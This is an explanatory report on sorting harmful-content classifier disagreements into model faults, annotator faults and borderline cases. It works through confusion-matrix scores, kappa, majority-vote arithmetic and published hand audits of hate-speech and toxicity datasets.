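# Sorting Classifier Errors in Harmful-Content Detection: Model Faults, Annotator Faults and Borderline Cases

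## What counts as an error in harmful-content detection?

A harmful-content classifier is a program that sorts posts, comments, images or chatbot messages into categories, in the simplest case "harmful" and "not harmful". Social media platforms use classifiers to find posts that break their rules, newspapers can use them to screen reader comments, and AI companies use them as filters on language models. Developers test a classifier by running it on content that people have already sorted and counting how often its answers match theirs. They usually count each disagreement as a classifier error. Often the classifier is wrong, but sometimes the person who sorted the content made the mistake, and sometimes the rules allow either answer. In an error audit, reviewers re-examine the disagreements to find out which of these happened.

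Companies that publish error figures don't always make clear what they counted errors against. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reports that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests by June 2026. Meta told the *Financial Times* that the models make 13% fewer errors than the reviewers and catch 10% more violations. To calculate either figure, Meta needs a separate set of decisions that it treats as correct, and mistakes in that set would change the results.

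### From written rules to reference labels

Building a classifier starts with choosing a scheme of categories and then writing guidelines that tell annotators how to label each text, as *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) describes. The correct label depends on what the guidelines cover. *xList-Hate* (2026) compared definitions of hate speech from international bodies, civil-society groups and platforms, and found that all of them combine hostile content with a target chosen for a protected characteristic such as race or religion. Under such a definition, a crude insult aimed at one person for no group-related reason is not hate speech, though a forum that bans all personal insults would still want it removed.

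Annotators, who may be people or language models, then read each item and assign a label. When several annotators label the same item, the dataset's makers usually reduce their answers to one by majority vote or by adjudication, in which an expert or a group makes the final decision. The result is the reference label, which many papers call the ground truth or gold label. These terms can make the label seem more settled than it is. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) objects that a majority vote presents a contested judgement as ground truth.

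Developers train a classifier on one part of the labelled data and score it on a separate part, the test set. Wrong labels in the training data can teach the classifier mistakes, and wrong labels in the test set can make its score inaccurate. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives an example of the first problem. Language models labelled TikTok comments for hate speech and flagged too many comments about border control. For classifiers trained on those labels, the topic's share of false positives was four to five times its share of the test set, compared with 2.4 times for a classifier trained on human labels. These multiples are rough because only about 11 test comments dealt with border control, and leaving the topic out barely changed the overall scores.

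### The confusion matrix and its scores

Comparing a two-way classifier's outputs with the reference labels gives four counts, which developers set out in a table called a confusion matrix. The counts below come from *A Comparative Study of PyCaret AutoML and CNN-BiLSTM* (2026), which tested hate-speech classifiers on Indonesian tweets.

| | Reference label: hate speech | Reference label: not hate speech |
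|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the tweet | 919 true positives (TP) | 233 false positives (FP) |
| Classifier passes the tweet | 192 false negatives (FN) | 1,282 true negatives (TN) |

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of all items on which the classifier and the label agree, here 2,201 of 2,626, or 84%. Accuracy is misleading when harmful content is rare. If one comment in a hundred is harmful, a program that labels every comment harmless is 99% accurate but catches no harmful comments. Researchers therefore prefer scores that focus on the harmful class.

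Precision is the share of flagged items that the reference labels also mark as harmful:

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 919 / 1,152 ≈ 0.80

Recall is the share of items with a harmful reference label that the classifier flags:

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 919 / 1,111 ≈ 0.83

A developer can usually raise one at the expense of the other by making the classifier quicker or slower to flag. F1 combines them in a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low:

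F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) ≈ 0.81

The second form of the formula adds false positives and false negatives together, so two classifiers can have the same F1 while making quite different mixes of errors. On a test set with 100 harmful comments, a classifier that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 35 harmless ones has an F1 of 0.80, and so does one that catches 70 and wrongly flags 5. *Beyond Hate* (2026) addresses this by reporting the false negative rate (the share of harmful items missed) minus the false positive rate (the share of harmless items flagged). For the Indonesian tweets, the false negative rate is 17.3% and the false positive rate is 15.4%, so by this measure the classifier leans slightly towards missing hate speech. The paper on those tweets calls its classifier somewhat aggressive, and it did produce more false positives than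 false negatives, but there were also more harmless tweets to misclassify.

False negatives leave people exposed to abuse, and false positives silence people who broke no rule. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, found both errors in five commercial moderation services, which missed implicit hate speech and flagged counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes a false negative in its ruling *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026). In May 2025 a Facebook user in Brazil posted a video that used a monkey emoji to refer to Black footballers. Meta's classifier labelled the post non-violating, and it stayed up after human review on appeal. It drew more than 22,000 views. Meta removed it in July, after the Board had taken up the case.

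### Measuring agreement between annotators

Before trusting reference labels, researchers usually check whether annotators agree with one another. Raw percentage agreement flatters them for the same reason that accuracy flatters a classifier: when most content is harmless, two people will agree on most of it even if they have no shared idea of what harm is. Kappa corrects for this. With *p*<sub>o</sub> for the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> for the agreement expected by chance,

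kappa = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Suppose two annotators label 100 comments. Both mark the same 5 as harmful, each marks 5 more that the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 85. They agree on 5 + 85 comments, so *p*<sub>o</sub> is 0.90. Each annotator called 10% of the comments harmful. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would have said "harmful" on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of comments and "not harmful" on 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, so *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. This low figure is consistent with their agreeing on only 5 of the 15 comments that at least one of them marked as harmful.

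Kappa depends heavily on how common the harmful class is. If the same two people had both marked 45 comments as harmful, both passed 45 and still disagreed on 10, raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.80. Comparing kappas from datasets with different shares of harmful content is therefore risky. The familiar scales that call one value "moderate" and another "substantial" are conventions with little justification.

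Detailed written guidelines can greatly increase agreement among annotators. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. Their raw agreement was 74% and their multi-annotator kappa was 0.20. The second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and reached 94% and 0.78. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second with only a short definition and agreed no more than the first (73% and 0.15), so in this experiment the increase came from the detailed guidelines.

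High agreement does not make labels correct, however. Two annotators who misread a rule in the same way will have a kappa of 1.

The experiment was meant to illustrate a choice that dataset makers face. In descriptive annotation, as Röttger and colleagues call it, the makers want annotators' own views, so different labels for the same post may each be valid. In prescriptive annotation, they want everyone to apply one set of rules, so disagreement points either to annotators who misapplied the guidelines or to inadequate guidelines. A platform enforcing a policy needs prescriptive annotation, and an auditor can call a label wrong, rather than unusual, only if there are written rules of this kind.

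### Model fault, annotator fault and borderline case

A hypothetical online forum has one rule, "no insults directed at another user", and annotators have labelled a test set under it. A classifier classifies as harmless three comments whose reference label is "harmful", so the confusion matrix shows three false negatives.

One of the comments, written in reply to another user, is "You are an idiot". The rule plainly forbids it, but the classifier did not flag it. This is a model fault because the guidelines support the reference label over the classifier's.

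Another example is "He called me an idiot", which reports an insult without insulting anyone. The annotator may have labelled it harmful because it contains the word "idiot". The evaluation then counts the classifier's correct answer as an error. This is an annotator fault, a disagreement in which the reference label contradicts the guidelines or rests on a misreading of the content or the task.

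The remaining comment is "Only an idiot would believe that", addressed to someone who has just stated the belief. One moderator could reasonably say that this indirectly calls the other user an idiot. Another could say that the remark is about a belief and that the rule covers only insults "directed at" a person. The rule does not mention indirect insults, so neither moderator has misread it. The comment is a borderline case because the guidelines and the available context support more than one label.

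The words "available context" matter in that definition because anyone who saw the remark without the comment before it could not tell whether it was aimed at anybody present. In January 2025, an Instagram user in Argentina posted a protest poem across eight images, one of which contained two slurs. Meta's automated system sent that image to a moderator, who could not see the other seven and removed it. The Oversight Board reviewed the whole poem and found, in *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation*, that the post fell under exceptions in Meta's policy and that the moderator could hardly have known this from the single image.

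False positives can likewise be the model's fault or an annotator's. If the classifier flags "He called me an idiot", which the annotators had correctly labelled harmless, the model is at fault. If an annotator overlooks "You are an idiot" at the end of a long comment and the classifier catches it, the comment appears in the matrix as a false positive even though the annotator made the mistake.

Platform staff use a similar division. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from a professional association for trust and safety workers, lists three likely causes of a drop in moderation quality: policy that does not fit its goals, reviewers who apply policy incorrectly, and failures of automation. The first cause is broader than this report's category of borderline cases, because it covers clear rules that give bad results as well as vague wording that produces borderline cases.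 If a classifier makes a bad removal by following a clear rule, it has made no error in the sense used here, and whoever wrote the rule is responsible.

The guidelines decide which kind of disagreement a case is, so the same output can be an error under one set and correct under another. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) ran four language models on HateCheck, a suite of test sentences built to probe hate-speech classifiers. All four models were wrong on the same 26 sentences, compared with about 2.7 expected if their mistakes had been independent. Of these 26, 24 were abuse aimed at an individual or at a group without protected status, such as "You are human garbage." The models called them hate speech, but HateCheck labels them non-hateful because they target no protected group. These are model faults by HateCheck's definition. On the imaginary forum, a classifier would be right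 to flag "You are human garbage" in a reply to another user.

### Why F1 cannot separate them

In a hypothetical test set of 100 comments, 10 are labelled "harmful", including the forum's three disputed comments. The classifier flags the other seven harmful comments and nothing else, so its precision is 1.00, its recall 0.70 and its F1 0.82. The three missed comments lower the score equally, but different people have to deal with each one. The developer has to improve the classifier's handling of direct insults. Whoever maintains the dataset has to correct the label on the reported insult, and perhaps check whether the annotator has mislabelled other comments. The forum's owners have to decide whether indirect insults are allowed, since more training data will not settle that. The table shows how several possible changes, each made from the same starting point, would affect F1.

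| Change | TP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 | 0.82 |
| Developer retrains the classifier, which now flags "You are an idiot" | 8 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Dataset maintainer relabels "He called me an idiot" as harmless | 7 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Owners permit indirect insults and the maintainer relabels to match | 7 | 2 | 0.88 |
| All three of the changes above | 8 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Developer retrains the classifier to match all ten original labels | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |

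Correcting a label raises the score even though the classifier has not changed. The last two rows are more worrying because both classifiers have a perfect F1, but the one in the final row would now flag a user for complaining about being insulted. A developer who looked only at the score would have no reason to prefer the other classifier.

If the owners instead decide to forbid indirect insults, the label on "Only an idiot would believe that" does not change and F1 stays at 0.82. The comment then counts as a model fault rather than a borderline case.

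The Indonesian classifier's 425 errors raise the same problem on a realistic scale. *A Comparative Study of PyCaret AutoML and CNN-BiLSTM* describes them as consistent with borderline tweets, which imply hostility without using an obvious term of abuse. This is a plausible account of which tweets are hard for the classifier, but it does not establish that the guidelines leave the labels for those tweets open, because a classifier can miss implied hostility even when a rule clearly covers it. The four counts also do not show how many of the 425 reference labels are wrong, and some may be. When four experienced annotators rechecked 91 reader comments from a German newspaper test set for *Digital Guardians* (2025), they unanimously rejected the existing label on five.

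## Why can annotators' labels not simply be taken as the truth?

In *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification*, Yang (2024) reread comments that a classifier had labelled differently from crowd workers, and judged the classifier right about 70% of the time. This is one person's judgement, but it suggests that many of the workers' labels on these comments were doubtful. Some doubtful labels come from carelessness, and others from missing instructions or context. Labels also differ because annotators have different backgrounds and opinions, and in those cases it is harder to say whether anyone has made a mistake.

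### Inattention and missing definitions

Some annotators hardly read what they label. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers discarded the work of 19 of them, about 15%, for poor quality, for example because they had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. Such checks catch the worst cases, but an annotator who keeps a normal pace and guesses on the last fifty items would probably pass.

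*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets. The makers of 69 either did not report quality checks or described them unclearly. Only 12 datasets used tests of the annotators, such as hidden test questions.

The same survey found 23 datasets (17%) with no reported definition of hate speech. The annotators may have had an unpublished definition, but an auditor still has nothing to check the labels against. Even a short definition may not help much. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, annotators with only a short definition tended to disagree among themselves about the same posts as annotators who gave their personal opinions, which suggests that people with little instruction fall back on their own views.

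### Comments without their conversation

The reply "nope, I don't think so" looks harmless on its own, but it is rude as an answer to "might it be that I am sincere?" Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) give this example in *Toxicity Detection* and then measure how often context matters. They gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw each comment alone, and the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. Three workers in each group judged whether each comment was toxic, meaning rude enough to drive people out of a discussion, and the researchers averaged their answers.

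The two groups' labels differed on 13 comments, or 5.2%. Few of the comments were toxic at all, so these differences affected a large share of the toxic labels. The workers with context found 16 toxic comments, nine of which the workers without context missed. The workers without context called 11 comments toxic, but four of these looked harmless in context. Some of these differences may be ordinary disagreement, since different people made up the two groups. However, workers with context also called more comments toxic in a larger sample, at 1.5% of 10,000 comments compared with 0.6% of another 10,000 labelled without context.

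The problem barely affects test scores. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that classifiers improved when they could use the previous comment. A follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), explains that comments whose toxicity depends on context are too rare in ordinary datasets to affect the average score. Classifiers made larger errors on comments whose toxicity depended more on context.

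Context can make a post seem more harmful or less harmful to annotators. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) took posts about eight identity groups and had a language model write a comment before and after each one. With this context, annotators tended to change labels from benign to toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and from toxic to benign for posts about the other groups. The conversations were artificial, so labels may not change in the same directions on a real platform.

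*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) makes the stronger claim that context is part of what makes a comment toxic. On this view, a comment removed from its conversation may have no correct label, and an auditor who cannot recover the conversation should treat the comment as borderline.

Showing annotators the whole thread does not ensure that they will read it. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers more of the earlier comments, the workers tended to ignore the context completely. The researchers went back to showing a single previous comment and, to make workers read it, asked whether it was more or less toxic than the one under review.

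### Unfamiliar dialects

African American English (AAE) is a group of dialects common among Black Americans. Some of its ordinary expressions look offensive to people who do not speak it, and classifiers trained on those people's labels flag them as offensive too. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score under 10%.

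The researchers then examined two large sets of labelled tweets, using software that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in AAE. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in one dataset and with the label "abusive" at 0.35 in the other. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) Of the tweets that annotators had labelled inoffensive, a classifier trained on the first dataset flagged as offensive 46% of those in AAE and 9% of those in white-aligned English. If annotators had also wrongly labelled some harmless AAE tweets offensive, the real gap could be wider, because any of those mistakes that the classifier repeated would count as true positives.

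The correlations alone do not prove that annotators misjudged anything. The first dataset consists of tweets found by searching for terms from a hate speech lexicon, so its AAE tweets may be unlike everyday AAE. Sap and colleagues say they assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

Their experiment is better evidence. They asked workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, and told some of the workers which dialect the tweet was probably in or what race its author probably was. Workers without this information answered "yes" for 42.5% of the AAE tweets. The figure was 33.1% among workers told the likely dialect and 30.1% among those prompted to think about the author's race. The tweets were the same, so many of the original labels must have depended on what the workers did not know or had not considered. The changed answers may not all have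 been better, because some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Annotators' identity and attitudes

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found no significant difference between Black and white annotators' ratings of African American English, although they had expected Black annotators to be more lenient. Attitudes mattered more, especially for posts hostile to Black people. They had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and fill in questionnaires about their beliefs. The higher annotators scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they rated the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). Annotators who believed that hate speech does harm rated the same posts as more racist (a correlation of 0.53).

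The link with racist beliefs was much weaker for AAE posts, at 0.09. In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, conservative annotators rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did. The researchers asked for personal opinions and did not define toxicity, so detailed guidelines might have narrowed these differences. But the researchers doubt that guidelines would remove them, because others have found racial bias in datasets whose annotators had detailed definitions.

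If outsiders misjudge posts about a group, one solution is to ask its members. *ModelCitizens* contains 6,822 posts, each rated by three members of the group it concerns and three outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders usually saw harm where members did not, but for posts about Asian people they more often missed harm that members saw. Identity doesn't explain all of this disagreement, because agreement was only moderate for every group, and two panels of three from the same community would also have disagreed on some posts. Still, Suvarna and colleagues had asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it targeted, which members are well placed to judge, and they used the members' answers as reference labels.

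However, members of a targeted community do not always agree with one another. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) studied slurs that some members of the targeted communities have reclaimed. Twenty-one annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities judged posts containing a slur against their own community, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. Their agreement was between 0.06 and 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. In interviews, annotators traced their judgements to family, upbringing and past experience. The researchers recruited this small sample through networks for people in AI research, so the results cannot show how divided these communities are. They do show that hiring annotators from the targeted community does not guarantee agreement.

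Some disagreement can't be matched to any known group of annotators. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, reanalysed four datasets, looking for comments whose ratings clustered at separate points on the scale. For each of these comments, they searched for a subgroup of at least three annotators whose ratings did not split in this way. In the two datasets with about five annotators per comment, they tried every possible subgroup and, for some comments, found none that qualified. They suggest that people who shared the relevant view may have been missing from such a small panel. One or two careless answers could produce the same pattern, and five ratings are too few to tell which explanation is right. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that 20 annotators per comment are enough to link such splits to particular groups with reasonable reliability.

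### Applying a rule or recording opinions

Whether an unusual label is a mistake depends on what the project asked annotators to do. Descriptive annotation collects annotators' own views, so if an annotator with strongly racist beliefs reads an anti-Black post and is asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", an honest "no" is correct. Prescriptive annotation applies one set of rules, and labeling the same post "not hateful" is an annotator fault if the guidelines count the post as hateful.

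In descriptive annotation, the only possible errors are slips, such as misreading the post, misunderstanding the question or clicking without looking. An auditor cannot identify a slip from the label alone, because any label could be an honest opinion. The DICES researchers therefore had to rely on signs such as working speed and repeated answers. Kappa, which measures agreement between annotators, cannot separate slips from opinions either. Röttger and colleagues point out that when a project invites personal views, agreement can show how subjective the task is but not how well the annotators worked.

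A platform that wants to know how many of its users would object to a decision needs descriptive labels from dozens or even hundreds of annotators from the relevant population. Prescriptive labels are suited to enforcing a policy, and they have the further advantage that outsiders can read the guidelines and object to them. But somebody still has to choose whose view the guidelines will express, and annotators must use their own judgement wherever the guidelines have gaps.

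Many projects don't decide whether their labels should survey annotators' opinions or apply a rule consistently. They give annotators a question and perhaps a sentence of definition, and the resulting labels do neither properly. For these datasets, "annotator fault" has no firm meaning, because an auditor who overturns a label is often just adding another opinion.

Even with proper guidelines, annotators usually don't record the reasons for their labels. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that they note which guideline they relied on for each item. A reviewer could then see whether an annotator had misread the comment or misunderstood the rule.

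### What a majority vote discards

Dataset makers often settle disagreements by counting votes. Of the 135 datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 48 used a simple majority, 27 used additional annotators, eight used meetings to settle disputes and nine left out disputed items. Under majority voting, a 3 to 2 split among five annotators produces the same label as a unanimous vote, so anyone who sees only the label cannot tell that one changed vote would have reversed it.

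How stable such a label is depends on the population the annotators come from. If a share *p* of that population would call a comment harmful, the chance that at least three of five randomly chosen annotators do so is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

| Share of population that would say "harmful" | Chance that the majority of five says "harmful" | Chance that none of the five says "harmful" |
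|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 59% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 33% |
| 40% | 32% | 8% |
| 60% | 68% | 1% |

If people split 60 to 40 on a comment, about a third of all possible five-person panels would choose the less popular answer by majority vote. A classifier that disagreed with the label might therefore have agreed with the label from a different panel.

The top row shows the most serious case for minorities. Suppose one annotator in ten recognises a coded insult against their own group and the rest see an innocent remark. The majority will label it harmful less than 1% of the time, and 59% of panels will have no dissenting vote for an auditor to notice. A larger panel makes a dissenting vote more likely, but it makes the minority even less likely to win the vote.

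The same arithmetic explains why majority voting is popular. If the rule is clear and each annotator independently makes a careless mistake 10% of the time, the majority of five is wrong in only 0.9% of cases. But voting removes a rare answer whether it comes from carelessness or from knowledge the other annotators lack.

### Many raters, the same conversations

Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per item. DICES (Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) has far more, so researchers can draw many small panels from the same pool of raters and see how much the results vary. In its conversations, people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. One part has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from raters in India and the United States. The other has the 350 conversations mentioned earlier, and all 104 raters who passed the quality checks judged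 each one.

These 104 raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the researchers counted the verdict as "unsafe". Just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Some of the conversations are mild. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the larger part of DICES, reproduces one in which a user says they are fine and the chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." A rater could find that considerate or a little cold, but it is hard to say what would make a safety label for it correct.

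A trust and safety expert also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and five other experts checked the label. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in 4% the reverse. A classifier that reproduced the experts' labels perfectly would therefore be only 66% accurate when measured against the crowd's labels, with about 105 false positives and 14 false negatives.

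These experts' labels are better for enforcing company policy, because the experts write the guidelines that raters follow. The crowd's ratings are more relevant for learning what users find unsafe, preferably as a full distribution, since a large minority may disagree with a majority rating of "safe". Even with 104 ratings, it is unclear why raters disagree, and Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design.

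### Is there a single true label?

Years before DICES, *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) listed seven "myths" of annotation, starting with the belief that every item has one correct interpretation. Its evidence comes from medical texts, in which annotators had to say how a sentence relates two terms. One sentence says that patients with kidney failure who received a contrast agent show signs of a particular disease. Some annotators decided that the agent causes the disease and others that the disease is a side effect. Both readings are reasonable, and most experts could not say which one the sentence expressed.

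Aroyo and Welty conclude that disagreement between annotators is informative. Their annotators all agreed that a treatment relation is expressed in a sentence where antibiotics are described as the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about a sentence on the use of DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce, which only hints that antibiotics treat the disease. Giving each sentence one label would hide the difference in how clearly the two sentences express the relation.

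They also doubt the usual remedies, which are expert annotators and more detailed guidelines. In their tests the crowd was about as accurate as medical experts (0.81 against 0.79), partly because experts marked relations that they knew to be true but that the sentence did not state. They argue that more detailed guidelines reduce disagreement without improving quality, because annotators have to choose answers they may not believe.

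Their alternative, "crowd truth", keeps the number of annotators who chose each answer, but does not treat every answer as equally good. The method first sets aside the most ambiguous sentences, so that workers are not penalized for disagreeing on them. For each remaining sentence, it compares one worker's choices with the combined choices of all the others, using the cosine, a measure of how similar two lists of numbers are. Workers count as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and do not generally agree with any other worker. In harmful-content work, the only annotator in a pool who understands a community's coded insults could wrongly be rated low quality.

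Criticism of the single label has continued. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025 and called the habit of treating annotators' disagreement as technical noise a "consensus trap".

The main reply is that a platform has to either remove a comment or leave it up, including when only 60% of annotators found it harmful. Even Wang and colleagues, who criticise majority voting, accept a single label where the guidelines are meant to have a single interpretation.

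This reply does not refute Aroyo and Welty, because their annotators were interpreting sentences whose meaning nobody had the authority to decide in advance. A platform's owner, however, has the authority to decide what its rules forbid. If the rules ban indirect insults, annotators who consider them harmless must still label them as violations.

The owner's authority settles only what the rules cover. Röttger and colleagues note that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave some room for interpretation. When a policy doesn't determine whether a comment is allowed, the platform must still keep it or take it down. The label then records a choice, so an auditor has no grounds for calling the opposite answer a model fault.

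## How do researchers sort a classifier's errors by hand?

Rereading disagreements between the classifier and the labels one by one is slow, so most hand audits cover only a few hundred comments. Researchers usually publish these audits near the end of a paper about a new classifier or dataset. They blame the label for anywhere from about a tenth to more than half of the disagreements.

### The procedure

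Audits differ in their details, but a careful one has five steps.

1. Draw a sample of the disagreements. Reviewers can cover a small set completely. From a large set they draw at random, and they sample false positives and false negatives separately because the two often have different causes.
2. Reread each comment against the guidelines. The reviewer looks at whatever context the annotators had, finds the rule that applies and writes a short note on why the classifier and the label differ.
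3. Build categories from the notes. Each category needs a written definition that another reviewer could apply.
4. Test the categories on new cases. If a comment in a fresh batch fits no category, or fits two that are supposed to exclude each other, the reviewers change the definitions and recheck the earlier batches.
5. Count the comments in each category once new batches stop forcing changes.

On the forum that bans "insults directed at another user", a reviewer who has read "He called me an idiot" and a few similar comments might create the category "reported insult, wrongly labelled harmful". The next batch contains "My brother called you an idiot, and he's right". The writer reports an insult but also insults the other user by endorsing it, so the label "harmful" is correct. The reviewer has to narrow the category to insults that the writer reports without endorsing.

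Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media*, used a form of this procedure called grounded theory, in which researchers derive categories from the data instead of starting with a list. They refined and merged their categories until each error fitted exactly one. Van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*, took categories from earlier papers and added others they found. A borrowed list makes audits easier to compare, but reviewers may overlook a cause that is not on it.

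A vague category can make an audit hard to use. In *Deep Learning Models for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Aluru, Mathew and colleagues (2020) sorted errors into four types. One type, "annotation's dilemma", covers ambiguous posts that they thought the annotators had labelled wrongly. But if a post is ambiguous, its label may not be wrong, and the remedy is a clearer rule rather than a new label. They gave examples of each type but no counts. They also relied on translations for posts in other languages, and a reviewer who has read only a translation has weak grounds to overrule an annotator who read the original.

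The size of the sample limits how precise the counts can be. If a share *p* of *n* randomly drawn disagreements falls into a category, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a category that covers half the sample, the margin of error is 14 percentage points with 50 disagreements and 7 points with 200. The formula accounts only for sampling error, not for reviewers' mistakes, which may well be larger.

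### Exclusive and overlapping categories

In an exclusive scheme, such as the one Vidgen and colleagues built, every error belongs to only one category and the shares add up to 100%. In an overlapping scheme, reviewers put an error into every category that applies. Van Aken and colleagues did this when they described the language of misclassified comments. One of their examples, "have you no brain?!?!", is a rhetorical question and contains no swear word, so it can count towards both categories.

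They studied comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages labelled for toxicity and tweets labelled for hate speech. The table gives the share of errors with each feature, leaving out errors whose labels they doubted.

| Feature | Wikipedia | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| **False negatives** | | |
| No common swear or hate word | 50% | 18% |
| Rare, misspelled or slang words | 30% | 43% |
| Rhetorical question | 21% | 10% |
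| Metaphor or comparison | 16% | none |
| Sarcasm or irony | 11% | none |
| **False positives** | | |
| Swear words | 60% | 77% |
| Quotes or refers to toxic language | 17% | 8% |
| Rare, misspelled or slang words | 8% | 17% |

The percentages for the Wikipedia false negatives add up to 128%, so some comments have two or more of these features. Making the classifier better at rhetorical questions might therefore fix fewer than 21% of the false negatives, because it could still miss some of those comments for another reason.

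An exclusive scheme avoids double counting, but it forces reviewers to pick one category for each error. If a classifier misses a sarcastic comment full of misspellings, they have to blame either the sarcasm or the misspellings, and without a rule they will probably decide inconsistently. Exclusive categories work better for recording who made the mistake, because someone has to be assigned to correct it. Van Aken and colleagues in effect combined the two schemes by first separating out the comments with doubtful labels and then describing the rest with overlapping features.

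A feature that is common among errors did not necessarily cause them. Swear words appear in 77% of the Twitter false positives, but the dataset's tweets were collected by searching for terms from a hate speech lexicon, and 77% of them are labeled "offensive". Swear words are therefore probably common among the correctly classified tweets too. To learn whether swear words mislead the classifier, a reviewer would have to compare its error rates on tweets with and without them.

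### How often reviewers blame the label

Van Aken and colleagues tested a classifier on the Wikipedia comments, and it produced 1,794 false negatives and 1,581 false positives. They read a random 200 of each and doubted the label of 23% of the false negatives and 53% of the false positives. The doubtful false negatives often quoted or discussed abuse, as in a comment telling people never to call another editor "an idiot". In most of the doubtful false positives, the annotators had missed spam or strong hateful expressions, such as "UR A DUMB RUSSIAN".

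If these shares hold for all 3,375 disagreements, about 410 of the false negatives and 840 of the false positives have doubtful labels, or 37% of the total. In these disagreements, annotators would then have missed toxicity about twice as often as they saw it in harmless comments. The Twitter labels looked much better. Van Aken and colleagues read all 113 Twitter errors and questioned the labels of 9% of the 55 false negatives and 10% of the 58 false positives.

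Labels can be much worse when nobody has read the individual comments. In *A Web of Hate*, Saleem, Dillon and colleagues (2017) labelled every comment in a racist Reddit community as hateful and comments from elsewhere on the site as not hateful. When they read some of the classifier's false negatives, most were ordinary remarks that it had correctly passed, such as a complaint that banning IP addresses achieves nothing. Most of the false positives, however, were harmless comments that it had wrongly flagged. They gave no counts, but concluded that their classifier probably performed better than its scores indicated.

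Vidgen and colleagues took far more care over their labels. They collected 20,000 tweets from the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic and sorted them into hostility towards East Asia, criticism of it, discussion of prejudice against it, and neutral tweets. They labelled counter-speech separately but merged it with discussion of prejudice for the classifier. All 26 annotators had at least four weeks' training from an earlier hate speech project. Two annotators labelled each tweet, and an expert settled the 22% of tweets on which they disagreed. The best classifier's answers differed from the final labels on 340 of 2,000 tweets held back from training.

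| Vidgen and colleagues' category | Share of the 340 | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator error | 17% | 58 |
| Model error, edge case | 46% | about 156 |
| Model error, plain | 37% | about 126 |

In the plain cases, a person could easily see that the classifier was wrong. In more than a third of them, it identified the wrong target. For example, it labelled attacks on India or the World Health Organization as hostility towards East Asia when the tweet also mentioned China. It also missed sarcasm, as in a tweet offering China an apology for bringing "some virus into your great country", and relied too heavily on phrases such as "Made in China".

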